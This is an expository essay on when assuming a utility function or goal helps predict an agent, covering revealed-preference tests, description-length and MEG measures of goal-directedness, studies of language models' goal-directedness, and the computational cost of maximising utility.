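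The observer can make that prediction before he has seen the agent hesitate, and it could be wrong. He derives it from the agent's utilities for outcomes, which he can combine with its beliefs in situations he hasn't seen before. The critic replied that the agent now needs extra machinery to manage its uncertainty, so the model is no longer simple. This is a fair objection to the model's complexity, but the critic thereby concedes that the utility function helps with prediction.

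The defender therefore showed that utility models can represent any computable behaviour and need not be enormously long. His critic showed that this is no reason to use one, since it would equally be a reason to use a giant table listing what the agent does in every situation. The defender agreed that such a table could model any computable agent, and said that the potential advantage of a utility function was that it could be more concise. The critic also claimed that predicting a person from a utility function takes more bits than predicting her from her interests and tolerances. Neither of them measured this, which would have required writing both models down and comparing their lengths and their errors on the same behaviour.

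Other commenters on Sotala's post defended a more modest use of utility functions. One argued that a person's true utility function is no doubt intractable, but that an observer can assume she pursues a much simpler one reasonably well. He pointed out that economists use this method to predict that people will buy less of something when its price rises. Sotala agreed that this can be useful, as long as we remember that it is a simplification that suits only some situations. Unlike the wrapper, the simpler function will sometimes fail to match what she does.

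### Fixing the alternatives in advance

A utility function can be wrong about an agent if the observer decides what it applies to before seeing the choices. For example, if the observer requires each car, basket of food or room to have one number that stays the same whenever the agent faces it, many kinds of behaviour no longer fit.

The simplest test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938 for consumers choosing what to buy. An agent that picks one option at a time breaks the axiom if it picks x when y is available and, on another occasion, picks y when x is available. For example, someone who orders fish from a menu of fish and steak, then steak from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, breaks the axiom because fish was still available when she chose steak.

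The axiom also applies when the observer sees only what a consumer buys. Suppose the consumer has 100 to spend, and a loaf of bread and a piece of cheese each cost 5. She buys 6 loaves and 14 pieces of cheese. The next week, a loaf costs 10 and a piece of cheese costs 2.50, and she buys 8 of each.

| Prices | Cost of 6 loaves and 14 cheeses | Cost of 8 loaves and 8 cheeses | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
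| Bread 5, cheese 5 | 100 | 80 | 6 loaves, 14 cheeses |
| Bread 10, cheese 2.50 | 95 | 100 | 8 loaves, 8 cheeses |

She could afford both baskets in both weeks, but she chose a different one each time. No utility function fits both choices if it gives each basket a single number and she always picks the one affordable basket with the highest number. The consumer who always spends 30% of her income on bread would have bought 3 loaves and 28 pieces of cheese in the second week. That doesn't break the axiom, because the basket would have cost 155 in the first week, more than she could afford.

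If an agent picks exactly one item from every possible set of options, the weak axiom is equivalent to Rubinstein's consistency condition, which says that an item picked from a set is also picked from any subset containing it. Suppose the agent violates the axiom by picking x from one set and a different item y from another, when both sets contain both items. The consistency condition would then require it to pick both x and y from the pair {x, y}, but it can pick only one. Conversely, suppose the agent violates the consistency condition by picking x from a set and a different item y from a subset that still contains x. Both sets contain x and y, so these picks also violate the axiom.

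An observer who assumes the axiom can therefore make predictions from a single choice. If he sees an agent pick x from x, y and z, he can predict that it will also pick x when offered only x and y, or only x and z. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong.

If the agent that goes in circles can go to any room at every step, it breaks the weak axiom in two moves, by picking B when C is available and then C when B is available. If it can only stay where it is or go on to the next room, it chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. No two of these choices conflict, so the observer would need a stronger version of the axiom, which forbids the cycle that the three form together.

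This also explains why the 1-or-0 construction always succeeds. It treats whole histories as the alternatives, and a history grows longer with every step, so "going to B, having started in A" and "going to B, having already been round once" are different alternatives. The agent never faces the same two alternatives twice, so it cannot contradict itself.

Even with fixed alternatives, a failed test may have more than one explanation. The bread buyer may have had guests in the second week, or started to dislike cheese. The observer is testing two assumptions together: that he has described her alternatives properly and that her ranking of them hasn't changed.

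### When a new description is fair

Sometimes an observer has good reason to change how he describes an agent's options. Suppose someone turns down a dishonest job that pays £500 and takes an honest one that pays £300. Later she is offered honest jobs at £300 and £500, and she takes the £500. She has broken the weak axiom if the observer describes her options only as sums of money, but not if he includes how she earns the money. It would be odd to call her inconsistent.

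The new description also lets the observer predict that she will turn down a dishonest £400 for the honest £300, assuming she prefers more money to less when both jobs are dishonest. Describing the alternatives as "£500 on Tuesday" and "£500 on Friday" would also remove the inconsistency, but it wouldn't help the observer predict what she will do the following week.

*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) discusses two ways of modelling such a person, both from the economist Amartya Sen. The observer can subtract something from the value of dishonest money and assume that she maximises the resulting value. Or he can assume that she first rules out whatever she considers impermissible and then chooses the best remaining option. In Sen's examples, both methods yield the same actions.

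The observer's utility function can still mispredict her other choices. Suppose he subtracts £400 from any dishonest payment. The dishonest £500 is then worth £100, so she prefers the honest £300. But a dishonest £1,000 would be worth £600, so he predicts that she would accept it. If she rules out dishonest work altogether, she will refuse it at any price. The observer could make the penalty infinite, but he would have no reason to unless he already suspected she was following a rule.

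Hedges and colleagues quote Sen's complaint that an "as if" preference of this kind "need not have any intuitive plausibility". They add that the observer has to construct new values for each problem, and again whenever social norms change, whereas a rule about permissible actions applies generally. This objection is strong if the observer lists every payment and its penalty by hand, but weaker if he includes permissibility in his description of the alternatives. He then only has to find out what the agent considers permissible, which he would also need to know to apply the rule.

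### The second most expensive wine

Hedges and colleagues also describe a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. From a list of wines at £20, £30 and £45, he orders the £30 bottle. If the restaurant adds a wine at £60, he orders the £45 bottle. These two orders break the weak axiom, so no utility function over the wines fits them.

An observer can avoid this by changing the description. He says that the diner wants the second most expensive wine on the list, whichever wine that is, and gives that outcome a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. The redefined utility function fits both orders and also applies to lists the observer has never seen. If another restaurant has wines at £25, £40, £55 and £90, the function predicts that the diner will order the £55 bottle, and any other order would prove it wrong.

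This makes it more useful than a function that gives 1 to whatever the diner does. But, as with the gaze rule, the observer had to discover the diner's rule before he could write the function, and the rule makes the same prediction by itself.

Hedges and colleagues propose writing the rule down directly, as a function that takes the whole price list and returns the prices the diner would find acceptable. One such function returns the highest price, and another returns the second-highest. The observer can then describe a different way of choosing without inventing new things for the diner to want.

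Rules are easier to combine than the utility functions fitted to them. Suppose the diner prefers Chardonnay to Riesling, so he first narrows the list to the Chardonnays and then orders the second most expensive of them. The restaurant has Chardonnays at £25, £35 and £50, and Rieslings at £60 and £70, so he orders the £35 Chardonnay. The old utility function gives 1 to the second most expensive wine on the whole list, which is the £60 Riesling. Adding 2 points for any Chardonnay doesn't fix this, because all three Chardonnays then score 2 and the observer can't tell which one the diner will order. The observer has to change the function so that it gives the 1 to the second most expensive Chardonnay. He can always make a change like this, but each time he is copying a change in the rule into the function.

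The redefined function also gives a different causal account of the order, in which the diner wants a wine at a certain position on the list and chooses a bottle to get it. Hedges and colleagues point out that the two models can match in every outcome and still differ in this way. Their own model leaves the cause open. The diner may be following a habit, or the rule may result from sensible reasoning about something the observer hasn't included.

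The reason for the diner's choice matters once his circumstances change. If he orders the second most expensive wine so that his guests won't think him mean or extravagant, he might order the £20 bottle when he eats alone. If he believes that restaurants overcharge most for their top wine, he should keep to his rule when alone but drop it if a friend who knows the list recommends another bottle. If it is only a habit, neither change need affect his order. All three explanations fit every order he has placed in company and without advice, and so does a utility of 1 for the second most expensive wine. To predict what he will drink alone, the observer has to find out what he wants from the wine or watch him order when he is alone.

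## How can one measure whether assuming a goal improves prediction?

An observer can write a utility function that fits every bottle the diner has ordered, so a good fit doesn't show that the function is useful. The observer needs a test that the function could fail. One test compares the number of bits needed to record an agent's actions with and without an assumed goal. Another compares predictions based on the goal with random guesses.

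### Counting bits

Suppose a mouse starts each trial in the middle of a corridor, and an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which end to put cheese at. An observer knows where the cheese is and wants to record which way the mouse goes. If he writes 0 for left and 1 for right, 200 trials take 200 bits.

He may be able to shorten the record by assuming that the mouse wants the cheese. If a model gives an event probability p, a suitable code needs about −log₂ p bits to record it, so more likely events take fewer bits. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese in 160 of the 200 trials, and the model gives this a probability of 0.8 on each trial. Each success takes 0.32 bits and each failure 2.32, so the whole record takes about 144 bits.

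Anyone who wants to read this record also needs the model. Suppose it takes 30 bits to write down the goal, and 20 to write down what the mouse believes about the cheese and how reliably it acts on that. The total is then 194 bits, six fewer than before. In general, a goal is worth assuming if

L(goal) + L(beliefs) + L(behaviour given goal and beliefs) < L(behaviour)

where L is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. The third term covers whatever the goal and beliefs fail to predict.

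With 100 trials and the same success rate, the goal model would need 122 bits and the plain record 100. The goal model needs fewer bits than the plain record only after about 180 trials. If the mouse found the cheese only 60% of the time, that would take more than 1,700 trials.

The right-hand side of the inequality should be the shortest description that doesn't mention a goal, which may be much shorter than a plain list. Suppose the experimenter had alternated the cheese between left and right. The observer could then write "left on odd trials, right on even ones, 80% of the time" in perhaps 25 bits. Adding 144 bits for the moves gives a total of 169, which is shorter than the goal model's description. The 1-or-0 wrapper from the previous section always fails this test because it is longer than the program it wraps.

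Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, arrived at the same trade-off from Bayes' rule. He wanted a way to say which objects in a simulated physical world have preferences, and how strongly. If s is an object and u a utility function, then

P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

Here P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent trying to maximise u would have chosen s. Oesterheld suggests giving a utility function a lower P(u) the more symbols it takes to write in some programming language. If each extra bit halves the probability, taking −log₂ of both sides gives the function's length plus its misfit, minus a term that is the same for every function. For the mouse, the cheese model totals 194 bits, while a function that lists all 200 moves needs at least 200 bits. The cheese model is nearly 50 times as probable, even though the list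 fits perfectly.

Bayes' rule also handles goals that are too easy to achieve. Entropy increases around almost any object, so a utility function that rewards increasing entropy would fit a stone very well. But it would fit countless other objects equally well, so P(s | u) is tiny for each.

The result depends on the language. "Cheese" might be a single word in one language, while in another the observer would have to define it by its smell and shape. The extra length of that definition could reverse the result for the mouse, where the margin is only six bits. It couldn't do so over many thousands of trials, because the definition's length is fixed and the number of bits saved keeps growing.

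Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used Bayes' rule to compare descriptions that assume a goal with ones that don't. They described an object moving around a grid either as an agent that optimises a function or as a device that maps inputs to outputs, then calculated the probability of each description given the object's path.

### Comparing a goal with chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measured how much assuming a goal improves prediction, without accounting for the goal's length. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

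The observer first chooses variables. In the mouse example, they are the cheese's location, the direction the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. The observer treats the direction as the mouse's decision and assigns a utility to each outcome, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

He then works out how an agent with these utilities would act. He can't just predict the best action every time, because a single mistake would then be an event with probability zero. Instead, MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility the agent could achieve. For each one, they take the policy with maximum entropy, which is the most random way of acting that still achieves that average. The observer then assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

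P(action) = e^(β · EU(action)) / (sum of e^(β · EU) over all available actions)

where EU is expected utility. If β is 0, the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Going towards the cheese has an expected utility of 1 and going away from it −1, so the mouse goes towards it with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This is 0.8 when e^β is 2, since 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

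Finally, the observer compares the policy's predictions with random guessing. With n available actions,

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of ln P(action taken) − ln(1/n)

and for a series of decisions he adds up these differences. The best policy for predicting the mouse gives an average log probability of 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. Mice with other success rates would score as follows:

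| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average utility | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 0.69 |

A MEG of 0.19 nats equals 0.28 bits, which is what the observer saved per trial by assuming the goal. Over 200 trials he saved 56 bits, but describing the model took 50, so the net saving was six. MEG therefore measures how much assuming a goal improves prediction, without subtracting the bits needed to describe the model.

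A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores the same as one that seeks it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the first mouse could be given a negative score, but equal scores make sense for prediction, since knowing what an agent avoids helps as much as knowing what it seeks. Changing the utilities to +10 and −10 doesn't affect the score, because the best β becomes ten times smaller. The maximum score is ln n for each decision, so an agent that makes many decisions can score much higher than one that makes a few.

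When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the value of each action depends on what the agent will probably do next, so the calculation works backwards from the last step. A program can find the best β by raising it when the agent earns more than the model policy and lowering it when the agent earns less. For the mouse, the search stops when both earn 0.6.

If the observer doesn't know what the agent wants, he can calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. This is easy with only two outcomes, because rescaling a utility function doesn't change its score and the mouse can only prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or not care. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network as the utility function and adjust it to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

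### A walk along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent receives a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

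In the first experiment, they replaced a share of the best policy's actions with random ones. With 10% replaced, MEG was 2.4 for the true rewards and 26.1 for the best utility function the network found. At 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1. As they expected, an agent that acts nearly at random doesn't appear to pursue any goal.

The true rewards' poor performance at 10% is more surprising, because at least nine moves in ten were the best ones for earning those rewards. A likely reason is that under the maximum-entropy formula, agents make large mistakes less often than small ones. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in each of two places, and the wrong action reduces its reward by 10 in one place and by 1 in the other. If it makes the larger mistake 5% of the time, the formula predicts that it makes the smaller one 43% of the time. But these agents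 made mistakes at random, as often at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. MEG therefore tests a goal together with an assumption about how agents make mistakes.

The second experiment used agents that always acted optimally, and it made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to as many as four.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the true rewards | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
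| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that when many policies would reach the goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the true rewards does fall at first, though it rises slightly at the end. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true rewards do. The most predictive utility function can therefore differ from the one the agent was optimising. The search is also imperfect, because in the first row it failed to find a function about as good as the true rewards when it should have been able to.

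These were small tests on artificial policies, run on a laptop. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large problems. It also requires the observer to try out other policies in the agent's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

### Choosing what to measure

MEG's most important limitation for an observer is that it depends on which variables he chooses. Suppose the mouse always runs to the warmer end of the corridor, and the cheese happens to be there in 80% of trials. An observer who records only the cheese gets a score of 0.19 and concludes that the mouse is a fairly unreliable cheese-seeker. An observer who also records the temperature gets 0.69. If the experimenter then puts all the cheese at the cold end, the first observer will usually predict the wrong end, while the second will always be right.

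MEG measures prediction only in the situations the observer has sampled, and it uses the same behaviour for fitting and scoring. It therefore doesn't pass Berg and Gigerenzer's harder test of predicting new choices. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that checking a goal after deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit, but they leave this to future work.

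If the observer lets utility depend on the agent's own actions, the 1-or-0 construction gives every agent that never acts at random the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other things, such as the agent's position. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful, because the text consists of the model's own actions.

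In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that problems like these prevent any objective measurement. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could only eat it later. They also imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other must work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and models of such reasoning quickly become too large to compute.

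Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. MEG is zero there, but they argue that zero is also the maximum possible score, so the mouse is as goal-directed as it could be. This is a problem for someone using MEG to find out whether the mouse really wants cheese, but zero is the right answer for predicting the mouse's path, because assuming it wants cheese won't help.

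Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections do show that a score depends on the observer's model as well as the agent. But once the observer has chosen cheese as the goal to test, the mouse's behaviour determines whether it scores 0.19 or zero. They don't reject such measures altogether, but ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit.

### A goal as a preferred distribution

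An observer can also describe what an agent wants by a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a creature whose distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is then very improbable under the distribution, so the creature puts on a coat. If g(x) is the probability the distribution gives to an observation x, the utility of a series of observations is

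u = log g(x₁) + log g(x₂) + …

Suppose the mouse's preferred distribution gives probability 0.8 to cheese and 0.2 to no cheese. The utilities are then −0.22 and −1.61, and a mouse that maximises utility always goes to the cheese, as it would if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. Under the maximum-entropy formula with β equal to 1, the mouse instead gets each outcome with its preferred probability, so it finds the cheese 80% of the time.

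Levine notes that any bounded utility function over observations can be rewritten as a preferred distribution, so the translation adds no predictions of its own. But active inference, the theory from neuroscience that uses these distributions, has a second term that rewards the agent for learning about the hidden state of the world. Suppose the mouse can look into a box that it can never open. An active-inference mouse would give up a little cheese to look, while a mouse that only maximises the utility of getting cheese would not, so an observer could test which description is right.

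### Measuring language models

MEG doesn't separate what an agent wants from what it can do. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may reach the cheese only 60% of the time and score 0.02, however much it wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model's performance with what its own abilities should have allowed:

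goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was inaccurate. Everitt and colleagues estimated how tall a tower the model could achieve by asking it to estimate the height of a single block as a separate task, then simulating the towers it would have built with the same accuracy. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's real ones 16 cm, the model would score 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible improvement over random towers.

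The tests, run in spring 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced. Most scored below 1 on this task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build a tower than when it only had to find the height. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models' ranking was roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that a score on one can help predict behaviour on another, though all four involved stacking blocks.

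An observer who assumed that these models would do everything they could to build the tallest tower would have predicted more measurements than they made. The models may also have been trained towards other goals, such as finishing quickly, which Everitt and colleagues didn't measure. Even if a model scored 1, an observer who knew its goal couldn't necessarily predict each action, since many series of measurements can lead to the same tower.

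In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square on grids it could see in full, and checked whether each move was the best available. This was true of 97% of moves on 7 by 7 grids and 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

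One could therefore predict most of the model's moves, but not all its mistakes, by assuming that its goal was to reach the goal square. When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys are worth collecting in games. An observer who knew this could have predicted many of the mistakes.

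### What a score leaves open

A mouse could get a perfect score of 0.69 by imagining the cheese and planning how to reach it, or by turning by reflex towards the stronger smell. A high score also doesn't show that the mouse wants something for its own sake. Suppose the mouse can affect the cheese only by pressing a lever that releases it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse's score for the lever must then be at least as high as its score for the cheese, even if it cares only about cheese.

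Behaviour may not be enough to work out the agent's goal and beliefs separately either. A mouse that runs left may want the cheese and believe the cheese is on the left, or it may want to avoid the cheese and believe the cheese is on the right. Levine points out that, without further assumptions, many pairs of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour.

Looking inside the agent might settle such questions, at least for a machine. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in too many different ways for the goal to be recognisable from the weights, though they acknowledge that their program may have been unsuited to the job.

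Arghal and colleagues had more success when they trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The reconstruction was blurred but showed roughly where the agent and the goal were. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

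Over all the model's moves, however, the reconstructed grid was a worse predictor than the real one. About 87% of the moves were the best ones on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the reconstruction. Arghal and colleagues also altered the activity at the points where they had read the map, one layer at a time. This didn't change what the model did, so they showed that the model contained information about the grid, but not that it used that information there to choose its moves.

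## What does it cost to predict by computing utilities?

An observer who has found a goal that fits an agent still has to work out which action it favours. The most direct way is to calculate the utility of every action the agent could take and predict the one with the highest. There is a simple argument that he can skip most of this work:

1. To predict an agent, an observer needs only the action it will take.
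2. He can often find that action without valuing the others.
3. So he doesn't need to compute a utility for every action.

The first premise is true if he wants a single guess, but he may need the other utilities too if he wants probabilities. The formula that gave the mouse an 80% chance of going to the cheese divides by a sum over all available actions, so he can't use it without computing the utility of each one.

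Whether the second premise holds depends on the agent. A fully rational agent always takes the best action, and an observer can often find that action without checking all the others. Suppose a customer in a sandwich shop says yes or no to each of 20 toppings, and her opinion of each topping doesn't depend on the others. She could order 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different sandwiches, but the observer can predict her order with 20 questions, one per topping. Similarly, if a chess player can checkmate at once, the observer can ignore her other moves because none of them can be better. But if an agent may take any one of 1,000 cheques, in no particular order, the observer has to look at all of them to find the largest.

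In each case, the observer relied on knowing what the agent wanted. By this argument, he can avoid many calculations if the agent is rational, but he still needs to know at least part of its utility function, such as which toppings the customer likes.

A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computing power, so it may not find the best action. Predicting its choice by computing the utility of every action can therefore be wrong as well as slow. If the observer knows the agent's decision rule, he can follow it instead, in about as many steps as the agent takes. That may still be too many if the agent computes much faster than he does.

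An observer who predicts an agent by calculating utilities has to write down the utility function and search for the action with the highest utility. If the outcomes are uncertain, the observer also has to average each action's utility over its possible outcomes.

### Writing the function down

Suppose a car has 20 yes-or-no features, such as a manual transmission or a sunroof. If the observer gives each combination its own utility, he needs 1,048,576 numbers. If the utility function is additive, meaning each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, he needs only 20 weights.

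The saving depends on the assumption being true. A buyer might want a tow bar only on a car with a powerful engine, and a single weight for tow bars can't represent that. The observer could add an adjustment for every pair of features. That would take another 190 numbers, for a total of 210, which is still far fewer than a million.

### Searching for the best action

Finding the option that maximizes a utility function can be slow even when the function is short to write down. Suppose a shopper has a budget of 10 and can buy at most one of each of three items. Her utility for a set of items is the sum of their values to her, so three numbers describe the whole function.

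| Purchase | Cost | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 |
| B or C alone | 5 | 9 |
| B and C | 10 | 18 |
| A with B or C | 11 | 21 |
| All three | 16 | 30 |

If she maximises, she buys B and C. The observer can find this by listing all eight sets of items, including the empty one, ruling out the three that cost more than 10 and comparing the other five.

Now suppose she buys by value per unit of cost, starting with the best value and adding whatever still fits. A is worth 2 per unit, and B and C are worth 1.8. The observer checks A, which fits, and then B and C, which don't because she has only 4 left. After these three checks, he correctly predicts that she buys A alone. With 30 items, he would have to sort them and make 30 checks, instead of comparing over a billion sets.

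The observer still had to know what each item was worth to her to follow her rule, but he didn't have to value the sets. If he hadn't known her rule, he would usually have predicted her correctly by assuming that she maximises. At whole-number budgets from 5 to 16, the two methods give different predictions only at 10. An observer of a true maximiser could therefore use value for money as an approximation that takes less computation.

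Real shoppers choose between thousands of products. In *The complexity of the consumer problem*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) asked how hard it is to find the best basket when goods come in whole units. In their simplest version, each product has certain characteristics, such as making calls, playing music or storing photos. The consumer gets a utility of 1 if she has at least one product with each characteristic, and 0 otherwise. The problem is to determine whether she can afford a basket with a utility of 1.

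This problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed basket by adding up the prices and checking for each characteristic. But nobody knows a quick method for finding a basket that works, and such a method would also make it possible to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which computer scientists have sought quick methods without success. A method is quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

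The problem is hard because the usefulness of each gadget depends on which others the consumer buys. A large number of baskets isn't enough to make it hard, since the sandwich customer also had over a million options.

Gilboa and colleagues prove the same result for the smooth, well-behaved utility functions that economists normally use. Their proof uses a function that counts how many of the consumer's products have each characteristic, then multiplies the counts. If she needs only calls and photos, and has two gadgets that make calls and one that stores photos, her utility is 2 × 1 = 2. Without the photo gadget, it is 2 × 0 = 0. The formula is short, but finding out whether she can afford a utility of at least 1 is as hard as the original problem.

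If the observer had a complete table of affordable baskets and their utilities, he could find the best basket by reading through it once. But the table would be enormous, so the work would only move from searching to writing the table. Some utility functions are easy to maximize without a table. For example, a consumer who cares only about bread spends all her money on bread. The result therefore rules out a quick method that works for every consumer (unless every NP-complete problem has a quick method), but it doesn't show that any particular consumer's problem is hard.

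Settling for less than the best doesn't always make the search easier. According to *The complexity of choice and loss aversion*, finding an affordable basket worth more than a set threshold is also NP-complete.

An observer also can't always tell quickly whether a simpler function would fit. Economists call preferences separable if, for example, the consumer's ranking of foods doesn't depend on which clothes she has. *Testing for separability is hard* (2014) proves that deciding whether a set of purchases fits a separable utility function is NP-complete. The 20 weights for the car are easier to test, because each choice shows only that one sum of weights is at least as large as another, and computers can solve such inequalities quickly.

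These results give reason to doubt that people with many options find the best one. In *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, Bossaerts reviews two decades of research on how people approach computationally hard problems. He reports that people don't handle the resulting uncertainty as rational decision theory prescribes, but they don't simply avoid it either.

An observer who uses decision rules instead may still have a lot of computing to do. Predicting the shopper took only three checks because the observer already knew how she chose. An observer who doesn't know the rule has to find one that fits the agent's choices. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) does this with constraint programming, a set of techniques for searching through very large numbers of combinations.

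### Averaging over uncertain outcomes

Suppose each of the ten streets on the museum visitor's route can be clear or crowded. Each route then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible traffic patterns. Computing the utility of all 59,049 routes under every pattern would take about 60 million calculations.

If she only wants the shortest average journey, the observer can average the time for each street and add up ten averages per route. He can't do this if she wants the best chance of arriving before the museum closes, because a delay on one street may matter only if there are delays on others. But he can estimate that chance by simulating each route. With 10,000 simulations of a route, his estimate will typically be within about half a percentage point of the true chance, which is accurate enough unless two routes are almost equally good.

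Finding the best action can be much harder when an agent has many decisions to make that all depend on the same chance events. The economist Modibo Camara studied such agents in *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021).

His proof uses a standard problem that we can describe as planning a party. A host decides whether to invite each of 40 people. Each of her 100 friends has two wishes, such as "invite Ann" and "leave out Ben", and is happy if the host grants at least one. She will sit next to a friend chosen at random, and her utility is 1 if that friend is happy and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of any guest list is easy to calculate: a list that makes 73 friends happy has an expected utility of 0.73. But there are about 1.1 trillion guest lists, and a quick method for always finding the best one would solve every NP-complete problem quickly.

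Camara proves that if no such method exists, only agents with additive utility functions can quickly maximise expected utility in all situations of this kind. (In a 2018 poll he cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that no such method exists.) The theorem applies to agents that treat their decisions as interchangeable, such as an investor who doesn't care which of her assets a pound comes from.

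An investor with an additive utility function can make each decision separately. But if she cares only about her total income, an additive function would make her indifferent to risk. An investor who dislikes risk to her total income therefore can't both make all these decisions quickly and always maximise expected utility.

Camara also proves a less restrictive result for agents whose decisions aren't interchangeable. Their utility functions can include some connections between decisions, but not too many. For example, someone choosing where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat could work out what she would buy in each place, then compare the places.

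The theorem has no consequences for a single situation, because an agent could have memorised the best choice there. It also requires the agent to maximise every time, which may seem too strict. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara imagines a method that solves 99% of problems in a minute but takes a year for the rest. An agent that gives up after a minute and picks something else is always quick but doesn't always maximise. Camara replies that the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time, so anyone who finds this agent reasonable should change the definition. An observer who assumed that the agent maximises would still be right 99% of the time.

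A bigger problem for the observer is that an agent may do better by not maximising any expected utility function. Suppose someone must place 98 bets, numbered 1 to 98, that all depend on one draw from 100 numbered tickets. For each bet, she can choose a shared option, which pays £1 if ticket 99 or 100 is drawn, or a separate option, which pays £1 if the ticket with that bet's number is drawn. She wants the highest average square root of her total winnings, so a second pound is worth less to her than the first.

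| How she chooses | What she gets | Average square root |
|---|---|---|
| Considers each bet alone | 2% chance of £98 | 0.20 |
| Always takes the separate option | 98% chance of £1 | 0.98 |
| Goes in order, counting earlier bets | 99% chance of £1 | 0.99 |

If she considers each bet on its own, she always takes the shared option because it is twice as likely to pay. If she considers the bets in order, she takes the shared option on the first. Another shared option would pay only when she had already won, so she takes the separate option on each remaining bet.

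The last method is called a greedy algorithm. Camara proves that it always achieves at least half the best possible value for aims like hers. Under a slightly stronger assumption about hard problems, Camara also proves that an agent that decides quickly and maximises the expected value of some continuous utility function can't guarantee any fixed share of the best value as the number of bets grows. The greedy agent's choices don't fit any such function, so an observer who uses one will sometimes mispredict an agent that is choosing sensibly. If he knows the greedy method, he can predict all 98 bets with 98 comparisons.

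### Easier functions that fit the same purchases

If a consumer's utility function is hard to maximise, the observer may be able to predict with a different one. *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2010) proves that if a consumer's purchases fit any utility function, they also fit one that is quick to maximise. As *Complexity and economics* (2011) explains, the hardness results assume that agents optimise an explicit utility function, while the economic theory assumes only that their behaviour fits one.

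A different utility function can help the observer predict the shopper with the budget of 10. She bought A alone because it was the best value for money. If the observer treats A as worth 20 to her instead of 12, A alone becomes the best purchase, since B and C together are worth only 18. The new function fits what she buys at every whole-number budget from 5 to 16. It is also easy to maximise at these prices, because buying by value for money now always gives the best set.

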